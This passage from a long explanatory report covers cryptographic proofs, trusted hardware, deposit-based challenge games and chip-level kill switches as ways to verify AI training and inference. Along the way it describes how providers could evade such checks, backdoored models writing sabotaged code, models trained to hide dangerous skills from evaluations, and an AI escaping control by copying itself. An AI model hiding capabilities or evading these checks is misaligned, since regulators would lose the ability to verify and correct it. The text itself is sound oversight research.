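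Wang's proof of one matrix multiplication took 57 hours on a workstation, for an input of 24 tokens. About 95 per cent of that time went into the part of the proof that concerns the weights, and later runs can reuse that part. Each later run would still take about two and a half hours to prove one multiplication in one of the model's many layers.

Xia and colleagues list one exception, a vendor's blog post reporting that a system called Attestable produces proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single processor, which is faster than most people read. The claim has not been peer reviewed. If independent tests confirmed it, that would remove most of the objection that proving inference takes too much computation.

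Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and together these can take up far more memory than the model. Longer prompts add little proving time on small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 to 32 tokens made proving GPT-2 take only about 1.8 times as long, because much of the work concerns the weights and has to be done for even the shortest prompt. Lim and Yong took advantage of this by combining twelve requests into one proof. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the combined proof took 182 seconds, whereas twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long.

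### The model in the proof may not be the model in the product

Most proof systems round a model's weights and intermediate results to whole numbers, which changes the model. When Lim and Yong first converted a small model, they rounded so coarsely that it produced nonsense. After they fixed this, its top-ranked next token matched the original's in about 85 per cent of 334,705 cases. Jolt Atlas also simplifies some functions inside the model. Benno and colleagues report output differences of up to 55 on a scale where 128 represents one, which they consider acceptable for most tasks.

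A regulator could reasonably disagree. If a developer serves the original model but proves the output of the rounded one, the proof concerns an answer the user may never have received. The developer would have to serve the rounded version to everyone and show that it performs as well as the original.

### Checking a sample

A regulator can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose a provider commits to all its answers each day and the regulator then picks one in 10,000 at random for the provider to prove. If proving an answer costs 2,000 times as much as running the model to produce it, this would add only 20 per cent to the provider's computing bill. If the provider had used the wrong model for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. They would probably miss a single forged answer, even though it could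 matter more.

Lim and Yong sample parts of the computation behind a single answer. The provider commits to the values at the boundaries between 163 pieces of the computation, then proves the first piece, the last piece and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 middle pieces is false, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or less than 2 per cent. To deter cheating at that detection rate, a penalty would have to exceed 54 times the gain.

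The random choice of which pieces to check must also come from outside the provider. If the provider's own software derives it from the commitments, a cheating provider can keep changing the commitments until the sample misses the false pieces. With eight false pieces and a sample of twenty, an honest draw catches the cheating about two times in three, but a provider that can redraw escapes after three attempts on average. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

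Another method takes less computation but provides less certainty. The provider commits to the activity of every neuron in the model, and the checker traces a random path from the output back to the input, verifying each step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment and 12.4 milliseconds for the check, with a proof of about 3.4 MB. Allen and colleagues explain that this works well against a provider that secretly runs a different model, since two models that behave differently should also differ in their neuron activity. How to protect against a provider that invents the whole record of neuron activity remains an open problem. The method also reveals the weights along each path.

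### Proving an evaluation score

Proofs are better suited to evaluations than to everyday answers, because a regulator may need only one set of results per model and can wait a day for it. Liang and colleagues designed a protocol for proving evaluation results. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then reveals the test questions, and the developer runs the model on them and proves the score. Because the developer commits to the weights before seeing the questions, it cannot train the model on the test.

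The reported proving times for a 512-token text are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second for every model. These figures are sums of benchmarks for separate operations on made-up inputs, with some values interpolated, so a complete proof could take longer. At 131 seconds each, a thousand test texts would occupy one processor for about 36 hours.

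That is practical, but the protocol scores a model on a fixed text in a single pass. Many tests of dangerous capabilities let a model write long answers or use software tools for hours. A proof of such a test would have to cover every token the model generated, and someone would also have to vouch for what the tools returned.

The developer must also use the same commitment when it proves live answers, or it could pass the test with one model and sell another. Even then, a low score on a test of dangerous skills doesn't show that the model lacks them. If the developer had trained the model to hide those skills, the proof would still confirm the misleading score.

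### Proving a training run

A proof of a training step must cover the run through the model, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the change itself. Early systems handled very small models. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), one of them, VeriML, needed 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that took 1.5 seconds to run on handwritten digits.

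*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which could handle deeper networks. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about ten million parameters. The proof for a step was 1.63 MB and took 0.13 seconds to check. An earlier system, zkDL, could prove a step for a network with a similar number of parameters in under a second. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to proving time, partly because an image network such as VGG-11 applies each weight at many places in the picture.

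Later work applied proofs to fine-tuning language models, which means adapting an existing model to a new task. A common method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for this method, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and its system can combine the proofs of 10,000 steps into one of 2.6 MB. Xia and colleagues found no model size reported for that system, so its speed is hard to judge. At these rates, proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four days with that system and two to four weeks with VeriLoRA.

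Proofs are far too slow for training a leading model from scratch. If a run occupies a company's whole cluster for 100 days and proving is a thousand times slower, the same cluster would need about 270 years to produce the proof. Even the factor of a thousand is optimistic, because it comes from fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on. A developer could instead publish a hash of the weights after every step and prove one step in a thousand, chosen at random, which would roughly double the computation the run requires. This would catch a developer that falsified a large share of the steps, but probably not one that trained on a single batch of forbidden data.

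A proof can show that the developer trained on the dataset it committed to, but not what the dataset contains. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor later request a calculation on the hidden data, such as a check for a certain document. The developer proves the answer without revealing the rest of the data, which helps an auditor who knows exactly what to look for.

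The claim about computing power is the hardest to prove, because the developer must show that something did not happen. A regulator can count the operations in a proven run, but Lim and Yong stress that even a complete proof does not measure how much physical computation took place. The developer might have started from weights it had already trained in secret. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the run to start from public random numbers. But the developer might also have used a much larger secret model to write the training data, and the proof would show only that the run used that data.

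### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is much faster because an ordinary processor does the work once. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When software loads into the protected area, the processor hashes it and keeps other programs out, including the machine owner's. A checker sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the software's hash to produce an attestation. The checker then confirms that the certificate is genuine and that the hash matches the approved program. That program can also add hashes of the weights, the prompt and the answer to the attestation.

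The same method can cover training if the program records which data it read and how many operations it performed. Allen and colleagues call it highly efficient, though work that constantly moves data in and out of the protected area can slow down considerably. They report that almost half of Ethereum's blocks now come from software running in TEEs.

But the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could certify a fake chip, and a government might order the manufacturer to do so. This would seriously hinder an agreement between the United States and China if one side's companies made the chips. Researchers have also repeatedly found side channels, which are ways to infer secrets from traces such as timing.

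Physical attacks are a more immediate problem. In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three of them, all of which required access to the machine:

| Attack | What it compromised | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD protections on servers with older DDR4 memory | about $50 |
| WireTap | an attestation key from Intel's SGX, also on DDR4 servers | under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD protections on newer DDR5 servers, including Intel attestation keys | under $1,000 |

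With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign false statements about what a machine is running. TEE.fail showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protected graphics processors, because an attacker could run AI work without protection while presenting an attestation that the work was protected. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix.

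The companies' position makes sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents a server wants protection from hackers and other tenants, and it can choose a cloud company with good physical security. But under an AI agreement, the party being checked may own the building, employ the guards and have months alone with the machines. It could also easily afford a thousand-dollar attack. TEEs could still be useful if inspectors kept watch over the servers or if both sides placed them in a third country, but much of the security would then come from the inspectors.

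### What better proofs would not fix

The points above would hold even if proofs took no time or computing power to generate and nobody could break a trusted execution environment (TEE). The regulator would still have to distinguish between a record, a proof and a reason to trust the model.

A blockchain record shows that someone entered data at a certain time. Allen and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an AI agent used a model to decide whether to approve a payment, Jolt Atlas produced a proof, and the blockchain stored the proof's hash. Storing the hash doesn't verify the proof, because the hash of an invalid proof can be stored just as permanently, so someone still has to obtain the proof and check it.

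Registries of AI-generated media have the same problem. In a typical design, a company that runs an image generator signs each picture and puts its hash on a blockchain. Anyone who finds the exact file can then look up which company registered it and when. But cropping or compressing the picture changes the hash, so the search finds nothing. A person who runs an open model at home has no reason to register anything, so a missing entry doesn't mean that a picture is real. Someone can also register another person's photograph as their own. The date is the most useful part of the record, because it shows that the picture wasn't forged in response to later news.

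A proof of execution goes further and shows that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output. The proof would still be valid if the weights contained a hidden trigger that makes the model write sabotaged code. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates do not guarantee a model's safety more broadly. Deciding whether a model is safe takes evaluations, study of its inner workings and experience of its use. Proofs can only assure outsiders that the developer reported some of this work honestly.

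The main limit is that a developer can prove things only about the runs it declares. If it trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, it will not commit to the weights or produce an attestation, and its published proofs about other models can all still be true. Inspectors have to find such a run by other means, such as chip sales, electricity use, satellite pictures or whistleblowers. Another proposal is to make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission.

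### When a signed log is enough

None of these proofs needs a blockchain. A developer can email one to a regulator, who can check it on a laptop. The two do need a shared record of the order of events, because the developer must commit to the weights before it sees the test, and to an answer before it learns which pieces the auditor will check. An ordinary signed log can provide that record if the regulator trusts its operator. The random choices of what to check can come from the auditor or from a public source that neither side controls. Lim and Yong add that the log must accept only one set of commitments per request, or a cheater could register several and keep the one that drew the most favorable checks. A media registry also needs little more than a log.

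A blockchain helps mainly when the parties cannot agree on an operator or want a proof to release money automatically. In the second case, the smart contract has to check the proof itself, which limits the choice of proof system. Liang and colleagues' evaluation proofs are 17 to 20 MiB for the smaller models, far too large for an ordinary blockchain, and Benno and colleagues say that checking Jolt Atlas proofs on Ethereum remains difficult. Wang's proofs of 32 to 36 kB would fit more easily, but they take days to make. For now, a contract that pays out on the result of a large model's computation would need to rely on attestations from TEEs, or on deposits and a period in which others can challenge the result.

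## Can a deposit at risk keep those who run AI computations honest?

A smart contract can also accept a result without checking it, as long as someone stands to lose money if the result is false. In this arrangement, called optimistic verification, a provider runs the model, posts the answer and locks up a deposit. Anyone who repeats the computation and gets a different answer can open a dispute by locking up a deposit of their own. If nobody disputes the answer before a deadline, it becomes final and the provider collects its fee. Answering honestly costs little more than running the model, because nobody has to produce a proof.

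The hard part is settling a dispute. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that a blockchain cannot determine whether the provider or the challenger is dishonest from their claims alone. It also can't check by running the model, which is far too large.

### Finding the one false step

Suppose the provider and the challenger have both run a program of one billion steps and got different answers. Each has kept a trace, a record of the computer's memory after every step, and has committed to the whole trace with a hash. The two traces agree at the start and differ at the end, so they must first diverge at some step.

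The contract requires both parties to submit the state of memory after step 500 million, with proof that it matches their commitments. If the states are the same, the traces diverge in the second half, and otherwise they diverge in the first. The contract then repeats the procedure on that half. Thirty rounds are enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. This leaves one step, and the parties agree on the memory before it but not after it. The contract runs that step and takes the deposit of whoever got it wrong.

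*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to work that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions outside the main ledger, already use it. But the method can be slow. If the parties have a day to reply in each round, a dispute over a billion steps can last a month. Even an undisputed answer isn't final until the deadline for disputing it passes. The delay is acceptable for a payment that can wait, but not for an AI agent that has to send an email now.

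### Why neural networks break the simple version

The search works only if honest parties get exactly the same result. Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and the chip rounds after every operation. The order of additions therefore matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the chip subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they add up at the same time, and the split varies between processors. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they change the hash completely, so two honest parties could end up in a dispute that one must lose.

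The other problem is the commitment to the contents of memory. Systems such as Arbitrum use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each piece of memory, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left. A party can then prove what one piece contained by showing a short chain of hashes. But whenever a piece changes, the software has to recompute every hash above it, about 30 for a memory of a billion pieces. Allen and colleagues consider this unsuitable for heavy machine-learning work. *Agatha* (2021) reported that neural networks ran orders of magnitude slower in such systems than normal.

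Agatha avoided most of this overhead by letting the network run normally and searching through its graph of operations instead of its individual instructions. It added 3.0 per cent to the running time for three image-recognition networks. According to Allen and colleagues, someone has to lay out every possible path of the computation in advance, so Agatha cannot handle programs whose course depends on their data.

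Arun and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Gensyn AI, designed Verde for training as well as inference. A client gives the same job to at least two providers, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The providers save checkpoints, or copies of the model's state, at intervals during training. The referee compares the hashes of these checkpoints to find the first interval where they differ, and the providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints per round, three rounds narrow 8,000 training steps to one, and each provider repeats less than 6 per cent of its work. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where the results differ, and recomputes only that operation.

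Verde includes a library that makes honest results identical by forcing every chip to add numbers in the same order, which leaves some of the chip's capacity idle. Training a model with one billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374 per cent longer on the less powerful T4. Because two providers each do all the work, training that model on A100s would take about 3.3 times as much chip time as an ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs have a far larger overhead, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the original computation or more.

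However, the library works only for jobs that fit on one graphics processor, and it supports only 32-bit numbers. Developers train leading models on thousands of processors and mostly use shorter number formats. Verde also needs at least one honest provider, because if all of them cheat, the referee will accept a false result. The referee also can't run as a smart contract on Ethereum yet, because Ethereum has no built-in support for floating-point arithmetic.

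In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small differences in results instead of removing them. They ran each model on four types of Nvidia processor, recorded how far the results of each operation varied, and set the limits at three times the largest differences. A dispute over one of their models takes 11 to 13 rounds, because the search covers a few thousand operations rather than billions of instructions. The search ends at a single operation. If the provider's result for that operation lies outside the largest rounding error mathematically possible, the provider loses. If it lies within that bound but the challenger still objects, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured limits.

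A provider might exploit the tolerance by altering many operations slightly until the model gives a different answer. Yao and colleagues tried this on three models, with an attacker who knew all the limits. No attack succeeded under the measured limits, and none of 1,000 honest runs set off a dispute. Under the mathematical bounds alone, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The system therefore needs the committee, and most of its members must be honest.

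These tests may understate the risk for long texts. The attacker had to make the language model produce a word drawn at random from a wide band of its vocabulary, and that word usually scored far below the model's first choice. The failed attacks still narrowed the gap by an average of 0.8 to 2.3 points on the model's raw scoring scale, depending on how loose the limits were. The gap between two words with almost equal scores can be smaller than that, so a provider could perhaps steer a long answer in a different direction by switching such words many times.

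Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed the memory problem with a system called Arbigraph, which uses one graph to describe the computation and another to record how it ran. Reading or writing memory then takes the same time however large the memory is, and chips can work on many parts of the computation at once. In tests on matrix multiplication and language models, the speed-up from parallel work grew in proportion to the size of the matrices. Unlike Agatha, Arbigraph can run any program.

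| System | How it deals with differences between chips | Extra running time without a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agatha | makes results consistent across platforms | 3.0% for image-recognition networks |
| Verde | fixes the order of additions | 58–67% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 98–126% for one with 8 billion, on A100s |
| TAO | accepts differences within set limits | 0.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters |

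The low figures for Agatha and TAO don't include the challenger's computation. The challenger has to run the whole model again to know whether anything is wrong, and a dispute under TAO then requires computation equivalent to another 0.39 to 1.24 runs. The ledger also charges for each entry. Posting one result uses about 226,000 units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation, and a dispute uses about two million, compared with 21,000 for a simple payment. A provider of cheap answers would therefore have to post them in large batches.

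In all these systems the challenger needs the model's weights, a drawback that zero-knowledge proofs avoid. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for open models, although they suggest that a company with a closed model could give approved parties access. A leading developer might agree to a few vetted auditors, but the checking would then depend entirely on those auditors, and the ledger would add little. Yao and colleagues themselves say that a trusted central coordinator could replace the ledger.

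Protected hardware can also be combined with a challenge period. In simulations, the system in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) kept 99 per cent of the throughput of a centralized service and added seven cents to the cost of each query. This added cost is high for a chatbot's answer but very small for a decision about a mortgage.

### The verifier's dilemma

These designs work only if someone checks the results. A checker has to pay to run the model again and earns nothing if the answer was right. If nobody cheats, checkers lose money and stop checking, and cheating then becomes profitable. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

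Let q be the share of answers that are false, C the cost of a check, and R the reward for catching a false answer. Checking pays only if qR > C, that is, if

q > C/R.

Suppose a provider saves s by cheating on an answer and loses S if caught. Cheating pays unless checkers examine more than a share s/S of all answers. For example, suppose an honest run and a check each cost $1, and using a smaller model saves the provider 60 cents. The penalty is $1,000, half of which goes to the successful challenger. Cheating should then settle at about one answer in 500, with checkers examining about one in 1,700. Doubling the penalty and the reward would halve both rates, but cheating would never fall to zero. A customer might well tolerate one poor summary in 500, but a regulator worried about even one falsified safety test could not accept that rate.

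The challenger's reward also has to be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a provider that saw a challenge coming could challenge itself from a second account and get its whole deposit back. Even in the example, it could recover $500 this way, which would halve its penalty.

### Random audits and planted errors

Random audits keep the checking going when everyone is honest, because users pay for them through their fees. Yao and colleagues combine audits with voluntary challenges. In their example, the two together cover 5 per cent of answers, and one false answer in a thousand escapes notice because of the tolerance. The chance of catching a false answer is then 0.05 × 0.999, or 4.995 per cent. If cheating saves 60 cents and the auditors never condemn an honest provider, the penalty has to exceed

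$0.60/0.04995 ≈ $12.

With one audit in 10,000 answers, it would have to exceed $6,000.

A $12 penalty can be enough even for a business that answers thousands of questions. A provider that cheats every time gives about 20 answers on average before an audit catches it, and by then it has saved $12. This depends on fast audits. If the auditors report a day later and the provider handles 100,000 answers a day, it can save $60,000 before anyone notices, and the deposit has to be large enough to cover all the penalties from that day's answers.

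Repeating a random sample of the work is particularly effective against lazy providers, according to *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025), because faking a convincing result takes at least as much effort as computing the right one. Providers with some other motive are harder to deter. Yao and colleagues treat targeted manipulation as unprofitable because it would cost the provider far more than the fee for the job, but their formula leaves out any gain from elsewhere. If a false answer releases a payment of $1 million and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the deposit must exceed $20 million to deter the provider.

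Auditors may also skip the work. Under Yao and colleagues' scheme, committee members receive a fee when they find nothing wrong, so a member could approve every answer without running anything. One remedy is for the organizer to plant some results that it knows to be false and penalize any auditor who approves them. If one audited result in 100 is planted and an honest audit costs $1, the penalty for approving a planted result has to exceed $100. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

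Planted errors can also solve the dilemma for volunteer checkers by giving them something to find even when every provider is honest. Truebit, an early system for outsourcing Ethereum computations, was designed to occasionally force providers to submit a wrong answer and to pay a prize to whoever caught it. But the method fails if checkers can tell planted errors from real ones, and the organizer has to withdraw each planted answer before anyone relies on it.

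### Taking a developer's stake when it cannot prove its training

Allen and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of deposits. A community would decide how a developer should train a model, and the developer would lose its deposit if it failed to prove that it had complied. An ordinary penalty doesn't work when misconduct leaves no evidence, but under this rule the developer would still lose its deposit because it bears the burden of proof.

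But an honest developer would lose its deposit too, because nobody can yet produce such a proof for a leading model. Allen and colleagues judge that methods for verifying training "lag far behind" what state-of-the-art models would require. Training takes orders of magnitude more computation and memory than inference, and far more data.

Disputes like Verde's would not close the gap soon, even if the software worked on large clusters. If a training run costs $1 billion, a second provider would have to spend another $1 billion to repeat it. Few organizations other than rival developers own enough computers to do so, and a developer would be very reluctant to give a rival its data and code. Repeating only a random sample of steps would be much cheaper but, like a sampled proof, could miss a small violation.

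A program also has to be able to check the agreed rule. It could check "train on this dataset for this many steps" but not "make the model less biased." For now, a developer could stake money on narrower promises, such as publishing the hash of every model before release or submitting an auditor's signed report by a certain date. A contract can already check signatures and deadlines, though someone still has to trust the auditor.

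It is also unclear who would make a leading laboratory post a deposit. Ethereum's validators post one because they cannot earn the ledger's fees without it, but an AI company can sell its products without joining any ledger. Allen and colleagues see little commercial reason for leading AI companies to give up control unless regulators push them or it gives them an advantage over competitors. They add that AI companies have tried unusual corporate structures meant to serve the public, but these have proved vulnerable to pressure from investors and other powerful backers.

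A large customer or a cloud company could demand a deposit, but a government has the most leverage because it could refuse a licence to any developer that didn't pay. The United States, for example, already requires coal-mining companies to post bonds that pay for restoring the land if the companies fail to do it themselves. These bonds don't require a blockchain, and a government that can force a developer to post a deposit can usually fine it as well. A smart contract would mainly help if people feared that officials would let a well-connected company off, and only with violations it could detect.

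### When the harm is larger than the deposit

The deposits considered so far have to exceed what a cheat could gain. Accidents are different, because a developer gains nothing from a disaster but may save money by doing less to prevent one. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, but a developer with only a $5 billion deposit to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just $25 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. The deposit would have to exceed $10 billion to change that, and at 5 per cent interest, locking up that much money would cost $500 million a year. No deposit could compensate the victims if the disaster killed everyone.

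Legal liability puts all of a company's assets at risk without locking any of them up. A court can also punish carelessness that nobody thought to list in advance, which a smart contract cannot do. But lawsuits take years, and the victims may struggle to show which AI system caused the harm. If the company goes bankrupt, its shareholders usually lose only what they invested. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof", and such a defendant has the same weak reason to take care as the developer with the $5 billion deposit.

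Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims than a deposit would, at a much lower annual cost. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, $10 billion of cover has an expected cost of $10 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for careless work. But an insured developer has less of its own money at stake, and may become more careless if the premium doesn't reflect its conduct. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance cannot replace a deposit as a penalty for cheating. They also have no record of AI disasters to base a price on, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too.

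One model is the nuclear industry in the United States, where each operator of a large reactor has to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund up to a fixed limit. A similar fund for AI would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. However, the public would have to bear any loss beyond the limit, and the fund would pay out only after the harm had happened.

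## Could AI chips be made to stop unless several bodies sign?

Buterin's *d/acc* proposes a weekly permission for AI chips, meant to stop them before a disaster happens, whereas deposits and insurance make someone pay for one. Every new industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused, most of the world's AI chips would stop. Buterin would use this to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

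Buterin argued that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Until it was used, the ability to stop the chips would be little burden to developers. He preferred to restrict hardware because computing power has mattered in every generation of AI so far, while other rules can soon go out of date. His example was a Californian bill of 2024 that covered models costing over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for $6 million. Because the scheme does not aim to stop all computing, it could leave laptops alone, and Buterin thought the nuisance of getting a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending it to them.

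### Why every chip gets the same signatures

In Buterin's scheme, the three bodies sign a message that applies to every device, such as "all chips may run in week 14 of 2030". Each chip stores the bodies' public keys and checks the signatures itself, so the same signatures work for every chip. An ordinary licensing system would send each chip its own permission, so its operator could cut off one country or keep one army's chips running.

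This still leaves room for a secret deal. The three bodies could announce a pause, sign the message anyway, and give the signatures to one favoured laboratory, which would have good reason not to share them. To address this, Buterin suggests an optional requirement that the chip also receive a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. Such a proof is useful because it is short and much easier for a chip to check than the whole ledger, even though nothing here needs to be hidden.

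However, the chip receives only the data its owner gives it. It can confirm that validators with two thirds of the stake signed a block, but not that anyone else has seen that block. Enough dishonest validators could finalize one in secret, though they would lose their deposits if they were discovered. A failure of the ledger could also stop the chips. In the earlier example of a ledger with $100 billion honestly staked, an attacker could halt it for a week for about $4.7 billion in penalties, and the bodies could not publish a new permission during that week. A few independent signed logs could do much the same job as the ledger. Some web browsers already reject a website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that a public log has accepted it.

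### A normal week, a refusal and a stolen key

Suppose the bodies meet every Wednesday, see no reason for a pause, and sign the permission for the week that starts on Monday. They publish the signatures, which take up a few hundred bytes. Data centres download the signatures and pass them to their chips. Each chip checks them and runs until the following Sunday night. The owners send nothing back, so the bodies learn nothing about what the chips are doing.

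Each chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Otherwise an owner could leave some chips switched off for a year, save the signatures published in that time, and use them one by one during a pause. A checker usually prevents such replay with a fresh random number, as in attestation. But if the bodies signed a number chosen by one chip, the permission would work only for that chip, and the bodies could again favour some owners over others.

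If one body sees signs that an AI system is escaping human control and refuses to sign, the permission already issued remains valid. A warning just after Wednesday's meeting would leave the chips running for another eleven days, which is far too long if the system can copy itself to other machines in an afternoon. The scheme suits a danger that builds up over months. When the permission runs out, the chips that screen patients' scans stop along with those training the dangerous model.

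A thief who copies one body's key cannot authorize anything alone, and the body can keep signing while it arranges a replacement. The theft matters most when that body is the only one refusing to sign, because the thief can then sign in its place and end the pause. If a body loses its key, every chip stops within days. The chips therefore need a rule for accepting new keys, and anyone who can abuse that rule can take over the scheme.

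Each body could reduce both risks by dividing its key among several officials. One method hides the key s in a straight line,

f(x) = s + ax,

where a is random and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Three officials receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two of these values determine the line and therefore s, while a single value is compatible with every possible s. To require m officials, the designers use a polynomial of degree m − 1. In threshold signing, the officials use their shares to produce a signature jointly, without ever assembling the key in one place.

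### Two signatures or three

The chips could also accept signatures from any two of the three bodies. To compare the rules, suppose that each body has a 10 per cent chance of signing when it should refuse, perhaps because a government has threatened its staff, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing when it should sign. If the bodies fail independently, the chances of a wrong result are:

| Signatures required | Chips run when they should stop | Chips stop when they should run |
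|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three signatures protects better against coerced or stolen ones, since one honest body can impose a pause by refusing to sign. It also lets any one body threaten a shutdown to extract concessions. If two of three signatures are enough, it takes two bodies to force a shutdown, but the two with military ties could outvote the one without, which defeats the purpose of including it. Under either rule, failure is probably more likely than it would be if the bodies could only be pressured separately, because a powerful government could pressure several at once.

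One compromise would be to let a single refusal stop the chips for 60 days and require a second refusal for anything longer. A blackmailer could then do only limited damage, and the other bodies would have time to investigate a genuine warning.

Agreeing in advance on the reasons for a pause would also help. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an Israeli news report from July 2026, describes Buterin's proposal that development continue as usual until a trigger occurs, such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people are losing control of AI. Statisticians can measure unemployment, though they may argue about how much of it AI caused. The bodies would find it much harder to agree on what counts as losing control, the trigger that matters most here.

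### Tampering with the lock

Nobody knows a practical way to forge a modern digital signature, so someone who wanted to evade a pause would be more likely to attack the chip. These locks hold only public keys, so taking one apart reveals nothing that would unlock another, and the owner has to alter every chip. This is an advantage over attestation, where a single key stolen from a protected processor can support any number of false statements. But if altering each chip cost $1,000, unlocking 100,000 would cost $100 million, which a large company or a state could easily afford. A bug in the lock's software might let the owner unlock them all for free.

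The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of one proposal for a stronger lock, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor how the AI chip was used and enforce agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The rules could be much more specific than turning everything off. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), compares ways to build this, including new chips, additions to existing ones, and changes to firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. One of its designs puts the guarantee processor in charge of the chip's network connection, which would be a good place for a lock because training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data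 constantly. These reports set out engineering options, but someone would still have to build the hardware and have hostile experts try to break it.

### Chips outside the scheme

Buterin's lock would come with new chips, so old ones would keep running during a pause. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year, that every new chip has a lock, and that nobody retires an old one. After n years, the unlocked share is 1/2ⁿ. A pause could stop 90 per cent of the total after 3.3 years and 99 per cent after 6.6 years. Retiring old chips or adding locks through firmware updates would shorten the wait, though an owner who can install an update can often remove it.

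Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Smuggling is less of a problem for this scheme than for export controls, because a smuggled chip with a lock would still need the weekly signatures wherever it ended up. But Buterin's plan relies on random inspections to confirm that the locks are in place, and a smuggled chip could end up somewhere inspectors never go, where its owner could tamper with the lock undisturbed.

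A country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock. If its unlocked chips provided 5 per cent of the world's computing power before a pause, they would provide nearly all the computing power still running during it. Other governments would foresee this and might never agree to stop, so the plan needs every major chip-making country to take part. Ordinary graphics cards would also remain unlocked, and developers might train models on large numbers of them spread over many small sites.

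### How much time a pause would buy

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. If the amount they need halved every eight months, better algorithms would make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power in a little over two years, and for a 99 per cent cut in about four and a half. A pause should slow this progress, since researchers test new algorithms on the same chips, but they could continue their work on whatever machines remained.

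Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because his scheme exempts laptops, which he expects to catch up within about five years. The extra time would be useful only if people spent it on defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

He made a similar argument in November 2026 about the growth of data centres, which voters in several American states had just decided to limit. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports that he expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two. He concluded that slower construction does little harm and gives the world time to protect itself. His estimate implies that slower construction would delay those capabilities by two years at most. The delay may well be worthwhile if people use it, but it would be a poor substitute for knowing how to control the system when it arrives.

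### The case against having a switch at all

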